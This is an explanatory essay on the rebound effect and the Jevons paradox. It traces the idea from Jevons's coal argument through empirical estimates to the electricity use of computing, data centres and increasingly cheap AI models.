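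Politicians can also change the cap. Strong demand for electricity pushes up the price of allowances and gives industry a reason to lobby for more of them, while weak demand makes a stricter cap easier to pass. Caps in some other systems loosen automatically. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which covers power stations in several north-eastern American states, releases extra allowances when the price rises above a set level.

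A lot of AI's emissions fall outside cap-and-trade systems. About half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States, which has no national cap, and a prompt typed in Paris may go to a server in Virginia. The European cap doesn't cover the factories in Asia that make most of the chips. It also doesn't limit the nitrogen oxides from a gas turbine, which affect people living nearby even if a distant cement works offsets the turbine's CO2 by cutting its own.

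## What did Jevons claim, and how is the rebound effect measured?

More efficient machines usually save less energy than engineers expect, because each use becomes cheaper and people use them more. For driving and household electricity, most good studies find that this cancels 5 to 25% of the expected saving, at least in the first few years. Estimates for whole economies average more than half, and some exceed 100%, but they are far less certain. The claim that efficiency could raise total energy use goes back to Jevons's *The Coal Question* (1865).

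### Steam engines and Scottish iron

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons asked how long Britain could keep an industrial lead that depended on cheap coal. In the preface to the 1866 edition, he warned that coal might become expensive, though he called the mines "literally inexhaustible."

Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would lead industry to burn more coal. Many people hoped they would make the coal last longer, but he wrote that in industry "the very contrary is the truth". He reasoned that an industry's coal use equals the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. If blast furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, their owners make more profit, which attracts new investors who build more furnaces. The price of iron then falls and customers buy more of it. Jevons expected the new furnaces eventually to burn more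 coal than the improvement had saved. Even if they didn't, he thought cheap iron would help other industries grow and burn more coal.

Jevons's main example was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine was too expensive to run because it wasted so much heat, so it burned almost no coal in total. Thomas Newcomen, John Smeaton and James Watt each made the engine more economical, and each improvement led to new uses. By his figures, the best engines of 1850 raised about 14 times as much water per bushel of coal as those of 1769. Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third of the earlier amount, and their total coal use rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

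Jevons made an exception for homes, which burned about a third of Britain's coal. He thought that if households used less, most of the coal they saved would stay in the ground for later generations. This exception limits his claim to uses of energy where a lower cost opens up new markets.

Some of Jevons's predictions were good, such as that more economical engines would let steamships displace sailing ships. But he dismissed the possible substitutes for coal, and British coal output peaked in 1913. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) reports that the economist John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated".

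### The revival after the oil shocks

Economists returned to the question after the oil crises of the 1970s, when governments were setting efficiency standards. In 1980 Daniel Khazzoom argued that standards for cars and household appliances could save less energy than officials predicted, because efficient products cost less to run. Leonard Brookes applied the argument to whole economies, and in 1990 he used it to criticise energy efficiency as a remedy for climate change.

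Harry Saunders named the idea the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate in 1992. He used a standard model of economic growth, in which an economy produces goods from capital, labour and energy, to show that better efficiency could raise total energy use, an outcome known as backfire. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, object that the model largely builds in this result. It has only one sector, so it treats energy-intensive goods as perfect substitutes for all others. A model in which firms had to combine energy with other inputs in fixed proportions would give a rebound of zero. Data are therefore needed to determine whether backfire happens in practice.

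### Calculating rebound

The rebound effect compares the energy people actually save with what they would have saved if their behaviour had stayed the same:

> rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

If a new heater needs half as much energy for the same warmth, the expected saving is 50%. If the owner then uses 20% more heat, energy use is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 of what it was, a saving of 40%. The rebound is the share of the expected saving that is lost, which is 1 − 40/50, or 20%. The table shows other responses to the same heater.

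| Change in heating | Change in energy use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less | −55% | −10% |
| No change | −50% | 0% |
| 20% more | −40% | 20% |
| Twice as much | 0% | 100% |
| Two and a half times as much | +25% | 150% (backfire) |

The more energy per use falls, the more use has to grow to cancel the saving. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the break-even growth in use as η ÷ (1 − η), where η is the share by which energy per use falls. An 11% increase in use cancels the saving from a 10% improvement, while use has to reach ten times its original level to cancel the saving from a 90% improvement.

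Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of one efficiency gain, so they often estimate direct rebound from the price elasticity of demand. Suppose energy is the only cost of a service, and demand for the service has a price elasticity of 0.5. A 1% cut in energy per use lowers the cost of each use by 1%, so people use the service 0.5% more. Energy use falls by about 0.5% instead of 1%, so the rebound is 50%, which equals the elasticity.

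Most services have other costs too. If energy makes up a share s of the cost, a 1% cut in energy per use lowers the total cost by only s%, and use grows by s times the elasticity:

> direct rebound ≈ s × price elasticity of demand

If energy makes up a fifth of the total cost and the elasticity is 0.5, the rebound is only 10%. Backfire would then require an elasticity above 5, instead of above 1 when energy is the only cost. This matters a lot for computers, which often cost far more than the electricity they use.

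The rule is exact only for small changes. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 while the cost of a service halves, use rises by 41% and the rebound is 41%, not 50%. The rule also assumes that nothing else about the product improves. Watt's engines used less coal and could also do jobs that older engines couldn't. If a more efficient machine is also faster, cheaper to buy or more useful, its use may grow much more than the rule predicts, and only part of that growth is a response to the energy saving.

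### From one driver to the whole economy

Direct rebound is extra use of whatever became more efficient, as when someone buys a fuel-efficient car and drives further. Indirect rebound comes from spending the money saved on other things. Spending it on a flight cancels more of the energy saving than spending it on books.

Economy-wide rebound includes both of these as well as changes in prices, production and growth. If American cars use less petrol, the world oil price falls and people elsewhere buy more oil. The share of the saving lost this way is roughly:

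> price rebound ≈ demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

With a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1, the loss is 29%, close to the 30% that Gillingham and colleagues cite for oil. With a demand elasticity of 0.6 and a supply elasticity of 0.2, which means supply hardly responds to price, the loss is 75%. The loss can't reach 100%, because the price stays low only while total demand is below its original level.

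Backfire across an economy must therefore have some other cause, which Jevons thought was growth. Efficient machines make firms more productive, so the firms expand, and energy-intensive industries may expand fastest. The size of this effect depends on how easily firms and households can replace labour, materials or other goods with energy. Gillingham and colleagues expect it to be small because they think energy mostly complements other inputs, since a factory can't replace its workers with electricity alone. They admit that nobody has measured the effect well.

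### Driving, laundry and air conditioning

The best evidence covers direct rebound in rich countries. Gillingham and colleagues collected these short- and medium-run elasticities from studies that tried to separate cause from coincidence. If people respond to efficiency gains as they do to lower prices, an elasticity of 0.10 implies a direct rebound of about 10%.

| Activity and place | Period | Price elasticity |
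|---|---|---|
| Driving in Canada | 1990–2004 | 0.08 |
| Driving new cars in California | 2001–2009 | 0.23 |
| Driving in Germany | 1997–2009 | 0.46 |
| Household electricity in Illinois | 2003–2004 | 0.10 |
| Household electricity in California | 1999–2007 | 0.09 |
| Household electricity in Connecticut | 2011 | 0.12 |

Germany's figure may be higher because German drivers have better public transport and more expensive petrol. Most of the estimates imply a rebound of 5 to 25%. A 2000 survey by Lorna Greening and colleagues gave 10 to 30% for driving and home heating. Steve Sorrell and colleagues concluded in 2009 that direct rebound for household energy in rich countries was generally below 30%.

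Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender compared driving across American states from 1966 to 2001. They estimated a rebound of about 4.5% in the short run and 22% in the long run, and found that it shrank as incomes rose. The long-run figure is harder to estimate, and it is higher because people can eventually change their car, job or home. Other work uses a long-run figure of about 32% for road transport.

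Estimating the rebound effect from price elasticities assumes that drivers respond equally to cheaper petrol and a more efficient engine. They may not, since they see the price of petrol at every fill-up but rarely calculate their cost per mile. Gillingham and colleagues cite one study that found a weaker response to efficiency, one that found a stronger response, and one that found no difference.

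Field trials avoid this assumption, but the new machines they test can differ from the old ones in more than running costs. In an American trial, Lucas Davis studied households that received efficient washing machines. They washed only slightly more, with an elasticity of 0.06, by putting more clothes in each load. The new machines were also bigger and gentler on clothes, so even this small increase wasn't purely a response to lower running costs.

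The problem was much larger in a Mexican programme that helped people replace old appliances. New refrigerators cut electricity use by only 7%, and households that replaced their air conditioners used more electricity than before. The programme saved less than planners hoped. It doesn't show how people respond to efficiency alone, though many people cite such results as backfire. Gillingham and colleagues suggest that the new appliances may have been larger or quieter, and the subsidy also gave households more money to spend.

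Indirect rebound adds about 5 to 15 percentage points, although researchers usually have to assume that people spend the money they save the same way as the rest of their income. Gillingham and colleagues estimate combined direct and indirect rebound at 20 to 40% in most cases.

### Two centuries of cheaper light

Light is the usual example of a much larger effect. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson reconstructed its price and use in Britain over several centuries. By 2000, light cost less than a three-thousandth of its 1800 price, and the average person used about 6,500 times as much. Spending on light per person therefore roughly doubled, while income per person rose fifteenfold.

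As people grew richer, they would have bought more light even without better lamps, and cheaper fuels also lowered its price. Fouquet and Pearson tried to separate the effects of price and income, and estimated that the price elasticity of light reached about 1.7 in the late nineteenth century and later fell to about 0.5. If energy was most of the cost, efficient lamps probably caused backfire when most homes were dim, whereas today they save energy because people whose rooms are already bright have little reason to double the lighting.

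In 2010, Jeff Tsao and colleagues found that people in very different countries and centuries had spent a similar share of national income on light, about 0.7%. If that share stays constant, halving the cost of light doubles its use, a rebound of 100%. Gillingham and colleagues don't accept this as a causal estimate, because long historical series mix the effects of efficiency with those of economic growth and better lighting.

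### Estimates for whole economies

*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies. In 21 of them, researchers built a computer model of an economy in which prices, wages and trade adjust to one another. They ran it with and without an efficiency gain and compared the energy use. The average rebound was 58% in these studies and 71% in the other 12, which used a range of methods. Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings, and that many global energy scenarios leave out some of its causes.

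The estimates behind these averages differ widely. When researchers varied the assumptions in the 21 models, rebound ranged from about 12% to more than 200%, excluding a few outliers. One model gave about 30% for Britain, while another gave over 100% for Scotland, largely because Scotland exports so much electricity. Changing only the assumption about how readily people would take on more work raised the British rebound for electricity from 21% to 47%. The most important assumption is how easily firms can substitute energy for other inputs, and published estimates of this are contradictory. So the large rebound in most models is weaker evidence than 33 independent measurements would be.

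The figures also refer to energy use and can be wrong for emissions. In one model, more efficient homes reduced a country's energy use but increased its CO2 emissions, because the homes had run largely on low-carbon electricity and some of the rebound took place in sectors that burned fossil fuels.

Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2019), in *Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions*, tried to rely less on assumptions. They used American data on energy use, energy prices and GDP, the total output of the economy. They used a statistical method to find sudden falls in energy use that neither prices nor GDP explain, treated these as efficiency gains, and tracked energy use over the next few years. If energy use returns to its old path, the rebound is 100%. The table gives the results from one of the four versions of their method, with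 90% confidence intervals.

| Time after the gain | Monthly data, 1992–2016 | Quarterly data, 1973–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 78% (61 to 88%) | 61% (34 to 68%) |
| 2 years | 94% (76 to 104%) | 90% (57 to 103%) |
| 4 years | 101% (91 to 110%) | 116% (81 to 138%) |
| 6 years | 101% (95 to 108%) | 123% (94 to 147%) |

Bruns, Moneta and Stern conclude, in the version of their paper published in 2021, that efficiency saves no energy in the long run. But it still saves energy in the first years, which reduces the CO2 that accumulates in the atmosphere.

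The method's weak point is its definition of an efficiency gain. If a large factory closes for six months for repairs, energy use can fall by more than GDP and prices explain, then recover when it reopens. The method could count the fall as an efficiency gain and the recovery as rebound. Bruns and colleagues also point out that the method can understate rebound because it doesn't detect immediate increases in use, so a true rebound of 50% could appear as 33%.

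In December 2025, Marcio Santetti's *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* estimated the rebound at high and low points of the American economy between 1980 and 2020, using a related method that lets the response change over time. In almost every period, the rebound was close to 100% within about three years, usually just below. Clear backfire appeared only in the monthly estimates for the early 1990s. But Santetti first removed the long-run trend from energy use. Deviations from that trend tend to fade whatever caused them, so this is a poor way to find out whether efficiency lowers energy use permanently.

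Gillingham and colleagues, writing before these two studies, guessed that total rebound would rarely exceed 60%. They reached this figure by adding 30% for consumers' direct and indirect responses, 25% for lower energy prices and 5% for growth. Economy-wide estimates are usually larger than direct ones because they include all these effects. In an Austrian model that Santetti describes, direct rebound was only 8 to 12% of a total of 65%. Economy-wide estimates are also less certain, because each further effect is harder to trace to the original gain. A rebound of more than 50% seems likely for many improvements, but the evidence that it generally reaches 100% or more is weak.

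### Why growth doesn't prove rebound

Testing for the Jevons paradox means comparing energy use after an efficiency gain with the counterfactual, the energy people would have used without the gain. Energy use often rises after a gain, and people often take that rise alone as proof of the paradox. Suppose a service uses 100 units of energy, and over ten years engineers halve the energy per use. Rising incomes would have doubled use anyway, but the lower cost makes it triple. The service then uses 150 units, which is more than before but less than the 200 it would have used without the gain.

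| | Amount of use | Energy per use | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Ten years later, without the gain | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Ten years later, with the gain but no response to it | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Ten years later, as it happened | 3 | 50 | 150 |

Comparing total energy use before and after an efficiency gain can make a partial rebound look like backfire. Here, energy use rose by half, from 100 to 150 units, but it would have reached 200 without the gain. The gain therefore saved 50 of an expected 100 units, so the rebound was 50%. The same comparison can also hide a rebound. If a recession had halved demand, total energy use would have fallen whether or not people had responded to the lower cost.

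Calculating a rebound directly from Jevons's figures for Scottish iron gives more than 1,000%, but that assumes iron sales would not have grown without the better furnaces. Railways needed iron in any case, and Britain was getting richer. Efficient furnaces helped the industry grow, but we can't tell from his figures how much.

Growing demand can also lead to efficiency gains. A company whose sales are growing fast has more reason to invest in efficiency, because each improvement will apply to more units. High energy prices encourage efficiency research too. In both cases, efficiency and energy use can move together for reasons other than rebound.

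Gillingham and colleagues describe the ideal test as a comparison of two identical worlds, only one of which gets the more efficient technology. Nobody can run that test for a whole economy. The nearest historical comparison comes from Arthur van Benthem, who found that developing countries use about as much energy per dollar of output as today's rich countries did at the same income, although they can buy far more efficient products. Rebound could be what offset the savings, but van Benthem also points to more energy-intensive consumption and to rich countries moving industry abroad.

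### What users gain

When efficiency lowers the cost of using energy, people respond by using more, and some of that extra use is beneficial. Someone who can finally afford to heat a cold bedroom uses up some of the expected saving but gets a warmer home. *Why 'rebound effects' may cut energy savings in half* (Brockway and Sorrell, 2021) notes that efficiency can also make firms more productive and help the economy grow.

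Gillingham and colleagues therefore think that governments are wrong to treat rebound as a reason against efficiency policies, or to try to minimise it for its own sake. Extra use leaves society worse off only if its pollution and other harms to third parties outweigh its value to the user, as can happen when the electricity comes from a dirty coal plant. Taxing the fuel would discourage use that is worth less than the damage it does and let the rest continue. The tax might have to be high to cancel the rebound completely. In the Austrian model, it took a 43% tax on fossil fuels.

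## What happened to energy use as computing became more efficient?

Computers could do more than ten billion times as much work per unit of electricity in 2000 as in the mid-1940s, and their efficiency has kept improving since. Their total electricity use has still grown over the long run. The main exception is the 2010s, when the world's data centres seem to have done several times as much work for little extra electricity. Operators achieved this partly through one-time cuts in waste.

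### Koomey's law

Koomey's law describes how fast the energy needed for a computation has fallen. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, and three colleagues compared computers by how many computations they could do per kilowatt-hour at full output. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* reports that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.6 years from the start of the computer age until 2000, but only every 2.6 years after that. Efficiency rises about 76-fold in a decade at the first rate and 14-fold at the second.

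For decades, engineers could shrink transistors and lower their voltage together, so a chip could hold more of them without drawing more power. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2000, partly because very small transistors leak current. Chipmakers responded by putting several processors on one chip, but this didn't restore the earlier pace of improvement, according to DNV's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency*. Supercomputers did slightly better than the general trend. Koomey's *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* reports that their efficiency doubled every 2.1 years between 2009 and 2019.

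Most computers rarely run at full output. A laptop is idle much of the time, so its energy use depends more on the power it draws when idle than on its efficiency at full output. Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD found that efficiency in typical use improved faster than efficiency at full output between 2008 and 2016. Cutting idle power could save even more in data centres, because older servers drew almost as much electricity when idle as when busy.

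### The 1999 forecast

In May 1999, Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. They argued that demand for computing was growing much faster than chip efficiency. They estimated that the internet already used 290 TWh a year, or 8% of American electricity, and that all computing used 13%. They expected that in ten years, "half of the electric grid will be powering the digital-Internet economy". The article summarised a report that Mills had written for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal-industry association.

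*Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces Huber and Mills's article and the dispute that followed. Huber and Mills assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts and used about 1,000 kWh a year. Critics from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the government and the electronics industry replied that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts. The article also gave average internet use as 12 hours a week. At that level of use, the equipment would consume 624 kWh a year if it drew 1,000 watts, but about 94 kWh if it drew 150 watts.

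Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, reported that correcting such assumptions cut the estimate of the internet's electricity use to about an eighth. He estimated that making and running all office, telecommunications and network equipment took 3% of American electricity, not 13%. National statistics supported him, since electricity sales grew 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 but only 2.1% a year after that, while internet use grew rapidly.

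By 2010, data centres used about 2% of American electricity, according to the National Association of State Energy Officials. That figure leaves out PCs and networks, but adding them wouldn't bring the total close to half.

We can learn little about rebound from the forecast, because its largest error was in how much electricity computers already used. It still comes up in debates about AI, though. McKibben, in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, quotes Amory Lovins, the energy analyst who disputed the forecast in 1999, as saying that such claims led to hundreds of unneeded power plants and that the same thing is happening again. The forecast's failure is a good reason to check the starting figures of any forecast, but it is weaker evidence against current forecasts that start from equipment shipments and measured power use.

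### Six times the work for 6% more electricity

In 2020, Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that the world's data centres had used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of only 6%. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, a summary by one of the study's authors, gives the growth in what they did with it:

| | 2018 compared with 2010 |
|---|---|
| Compute instances | 6.5 times |
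| Storage capacity | 26 times |
| Data traffic | 11 times |
| Physical servers | 1.3 times |
| Total electricity | 1.06 times |

A compute instance is a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. Virtualisation lets one physical server run many of them. Suppose a server draws 180 watts when idle and 300 watts at full load. Five such servers, each 10% busy, draw 960 watts together, while one server at 50% load does the same work on 240 watts. The operator saves three quarters of the electricity without buying a better chip.

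Cooling improved too. Engineers measure a data center's overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity it uses divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. A data center with a PUE of 2 uses as much electricity for cooling and power conversion as for computing. Average PUE fell by 25% between 2010 and 2018.

Both changes happened as companies moved their computing from their own server rooms to large sites run by cloud providers, or to shared buildings where they rent space. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that in-house data centres accounted for more than 60% of American servers' electricity use in 2014 and only about 10% in 2023. Large sites usually keep their servers busier and cool them more efficiently.

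Koomey's figures give a rough breakdown of the total. The number of servers rose 30%, the electricity used per server (including storage and networks) rose about 8.5%, and overhead improvements cut the result by a quarter:

> 1.3 × 1.085 × 0.75 ≈ 1.06

Most of the saving therefore came from each server doing five times as much work. Faster chips and fuller use of servers both contributed to that increase, but we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

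### Doubts about the plateau

Other researchers found more growth. In *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates*, Mytton considers two global estimates for 2020 credible: 196 TWh from Masanet's group and 400 TWh from Ralph Hintemann of the Borderstep Institute in Berlin. The estimates differ mainly in whether they include cryptocurrency mining and in the assumed speed of companies' move to the cloud. In *Data centers 2018*, Hintemann (2020) found that German data centres used 6% more electricity in 2018 than the year before, as large an increase as Masanet and colleagues found worldwide over eight years.

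European figures also cast doubt on a flat world total. *How much energy do data centers use?*, a summary of the research, cites an estimate that data centres in the European Union used 53.9 TWh in 2010 and 76.8 TWh in 2018. If both this estimate and the global one were right, data centres outside the EU would have cut their use from about 140 to 128 TWh while the cloud industry was expanding across America and Asia. That seems unlikely, so the world total probably rose by more than 6%. Even if it doubled, it grew far more slowly than computing.

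Forecasters who missed this made much larger errors. Multiplying the 2010 total by the growth in data traffic would have given a prediction of more than 2,100 TWh for 2018. Mytton, in *How much energy do data centers use?*, calls this kind of extrapolation a common error in forecasts for networks, whose power use depends more on the number and speed of their connections than on the data they carry. IEA 4E's *Data Centre Energy Use*, a review of published models, found projections for 2030 ranging from just over 200 TWh to nearly 8,000 TWh.

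### Rebound in the flat years

Total energy use can stay flat even when there is a rebound, because the rebound depends on how much computing people would have used if it had stayed as inefficient as in 2010. The table compares three assumptions about that amount, using Masanet and colleagues' totals and the fall of about 84% in electricity per compute instance.

| Growth in computing without the efficiency gains | 2018 electricity without the gains | 2018 electricity with the gains but no extra use | Actual 2018 electricity | Rebound |
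|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 194 TWh | 32 TWh | 205 TWh | 107% |
| 3 times | 582 TWh | 95 TWh | 205 TWh | 23% |
| 6.5 times | 1,261 TWh | 205 TWh | 205 TWh | 0% |

Efficiency gains raised total electricity use only if computing would have grown by less than 6% in eight years without them. That is hard to believe, because smartphones and video streaming spread around the world in that period. Zero rebound is also unlikely. Without the efficiency gains, the same growth in computing would have required 1,261 TWh, about 6% of the world's electricity, and the cost would have deterred some users. The true rebound could be almost anywhere between these two extremes.

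Virtualisation also let companies buy fewer servers, so some of the extra demand was probably a response to lower hardware costs rather than lower electricity bills.

Over a longer period, efficiency gains almost certainly backfired. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, drew about 150 kW. The world's data centres now draw as much power, on average, as 370,000 ENIACs. If computers had stayed that inefficient, nobody would have built so many of them, and computing would use far less electricity than it does. Jevons's argument about steam engines holds for computers over these eighty years, although they also became smaller, faster and cheaper.

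### Digital rebound

Some kinds of rebound in computing have little to do with the price of electricity. Vlad Coroamă and Friedemann Mattern described them in 2019 as "digital rebound".

Software can absorb the gains from better hardware. In 1995, the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster. If a new version of a word processor needs twice as many computations to open a letter, a chip that is twice as efficient saves no energy. Developers benefit because they can write programs faster and add features, but someone who only wants to write letters gains little. Lorenz Hilty and colleagues discussed this problem in a 2006 paper on rebound in information technology. Because Koomey's law counts computations rather than tasks, it can overstate how much the energy used per task has fallen.

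Computing also saves time, which people may spend on something else that uses energy. Someone whose films download in a minute instead of an hour may download more films or go for a drive. Time can also limit demand, since nobody can watch more than 24 hours of video a day. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that such limits slowed each earlier wave of demand, from search to streaming, which let efficiency gains keep total energy use stable. That may be true of individual services, but total demand was far from saturated in the 2010s, when the number of compute instances grew 26% a year.

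Replacing devices can also cancel the savings from efficiency. Suppose a new laptop uses 30 kWh less a year than the old one, and making it emits 200 kg of CO2e. On the average American grid, it saves about 10 kg a year, so it would have to last 20 years to make up for the emissions from making it. Software that stops supporting working machines adds to these replacements. Data centres, by contrast, have been keeping servers longer. Smith and colleagues assume that conventional servers lasted 4.4 years on average until 2019 and 5.7 years by 2023. Keeping servers longer reduces manufacturing but leaves less efficient machines running.

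There is little good evidence on the size of these effects. Cédric Gossart reviewed the research in 2015 and found few studies of rebound in computing. In the same year, Ray Galvin estimated rebounds above 100% for several kinds of electronics by comparing growth in use with growth in efficiency. His method assumes that efficiency caused all the growth in use. The 107% in the first row of the table above is based on the same assumption.

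### Why American demand started rising again

The United States has the longest detailed record. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that data centres there roughly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005, and that it was hardly growing by about 2010. The table combines their estimates with newer ones from Smith and colleagues. The last two rows are partly or wholly projections.

| Year | Electricity | Share of US electricity |
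|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | about 60 TWh a year | under 2% |
| 2018 | 76 TWh | 1.9% |
| 2023 | 176 TWh | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 192 TWh | 4.7% |
| 2025 | about 234 TWh | |
| 2026 | about 302 TWh | |

Smith and colleagues put the rise from 2023 to 2024 at 14%, not the apparent 9%, because they also lowered the estimate for 2023.

AI accounts for a lot of the growth. Servers with AI accelerators used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. But conventional servers' use also rose, from about 30 TWh in 2014 to nearly 60 TWh in 2023, so the flat period would have ended even without AI, though the rise would have been much slower. In 2016, the Berkeley laboratory's main scenario had American data centres using the same amount of electricity until 2020, but actual use from 2018 was higher than in any of its scenarios.

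Global data-centre electricity use seems to have started rising faster at about the same time. Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce an IEA series in which it grows about 12% a year from 2017. Growth at that rate from Masanet and colleagues' estimate of 205 TWh in 2018 gives 405 TWh in 2024, close to the IEA's 415 TWh.

The plateau depended on two fast trends nearly cancelling out. The number of compute instances grew 26% a year, while the electricity each one needed fell 20% a year. If it had fallen 15% a year instead, the same growth in instances would have raised data centres' electricity use by 77%, to about 344 TWh in 2018.

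Several of the savings that limited data centres' energy use can't happen again on the same scale. Without the fall in PUE (a site's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment), data centres would have used about 273 TWh in 2018, 41% more than in 2010. PUE can't go below 1, and Wiesner and colleagues report that the largest sites have levelled off at around 1.1, so perfect cooling and power conversion would save them only another 9%. The move out of in-house server rooms is also nearly complete in the United States. Chips continue to improve, but more slowly than before 2000.

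Masanet and colleagues calculated that the remaining potential for efficiency gains could hold electricity use roughly steady for one more doubling of computing after 2018. At the pace of the 2010s, that doubling would have taken about three years.

Some waste has since returned. Companies install enough AI servers to answer requests at the busiest times, so many are little used for the rest of the day. Smith and colleagues assume that servers running AI models for users will work at only about 20% of their capacity on average in 2030, and that an idle server draws a fifth of its maximum power. Using more of that capacity would cut the electricity used per request, much as virtualisation did for ordinary computing, but operators can do this only if users accept slower answers or other work can run in the quiet hours.

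## Has cheaper, more efficient AI raised total energy use?

Cheaper AI has probably raised total energy use somewhat, because some of the work agents now do would have been too expensive two years ago. But buyers' measured response to lower prices is only about large enough to keep total energy use the same, so it can't explain most of the growth. Saving electricity alone also hardly makes AI cheaper, because electricity is such a small part of its cost.

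### Efficiency, prices and growth

The energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, and better chips can explain only a small part of that. AI chips do about 30 to 40% more computing per watt each year. Epoch AI reports, for example, that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, which works out to a third more computing per watt each year. If Google's chips improved at that rate, the remaining 25-fold reduction must have come from elsewhere, such as smaller models, better software and busier machines.

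Prices have fallen quickly too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In early 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a hard science exam for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year and attributes it to economic forces as well as better hardware and algorithms.

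AI prices are a poor guide to energy use because they also depend on competition. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls 66% a quarter at first, but only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium until competitors catch up. Dropping that premium, or selling at a loss to win customers, lowers the price without saving energy.

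In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and that of its mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits efficiency for the cuts, but the gains it quantifies are much smaller than 80%. The cost of serving its largest model, Sol, had fallen 20%, and token generation had become a little over 15% more efficient. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to competition from cheaper Chinese models as another reason.

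Meanwhile, the number of tokens processed by all providers has been growing about tenfold a year, according to estimates cited in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could handle rose 4.6-fold in a year, although their computing power rose only 2.6-fold.

| | Change in a year |
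|---|---|
| Energy per median Gemini prompt, to May 2025 | 33 times lower |
| Price of a fixed level of performance | 13 times lower |
| Computing per watt at OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 | 1.3 times higher |
| Tokens processed worldwide | about 10 times higher |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6 times higher |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 1.5 times higher |

If tokens grew tenfold while electricity use grew by half, the average token used about 85% less energy than a year earlier. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different periods and AI-focused sites also use electricity to train models. Even so, efficiency gains appear to have offset most, but not all, of the growth in use.

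### The Jevons reading

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones and had reportedly cost far less to train. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost almost 600 billion dollars of market value in a day because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. But Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that use would skyrocket as AI became more efficient. The IEA and Zeke Hausfather raised the same possibility in 2026.

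AI use has skyrocketed, as Nadella predicted, but that alone doesn't prove a Jevons paradox. Economists can test for one by measuring how much more AI people buy when its price falls. If energy per token falls as fast as the price, total energy use rises only when the price elasticity of demand is above 1.

### How buyers respond to prices

The most careful estimate comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They mainly used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same open-weight model at different prices, because its developer has published it for anyone to download and host. Demirer and colleagues compared these hosts day by day, so differences in model quality couldn't explain differences in sales. They found a price elasticity just above 1 and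 concluded that a Jevons paradox across the whole market is unlikely in the short run.

The response to one host's price cut can overstate how much cheaper AI raises total use, because the host takes customers from other hosts. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 million tokens a day of the same model. One cuts its price by 10% and its sales rise to 111 million, an elasticity of about 1.1. If 9 million of the extra 11 million tokens came from the other host, total sales rise by only 2 million, or 1%. The average price has fallen by about 5%, so the elasticity for the model as a whole is only about 0.2. OpenRouter makes switching especially easy because it can automatically send a developer's requests to a cheaper host.

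The true response to price could be larger than the estimate for two reasons. First, a host may raise its price when it is busy, so high prices coincide with high sales and buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues say they can't fully rule this out. Second, a developer can switch hosts within a day but needs months to build a product that cheaper tokens have made worthwhile, so the long-run elasticity could be much higher.

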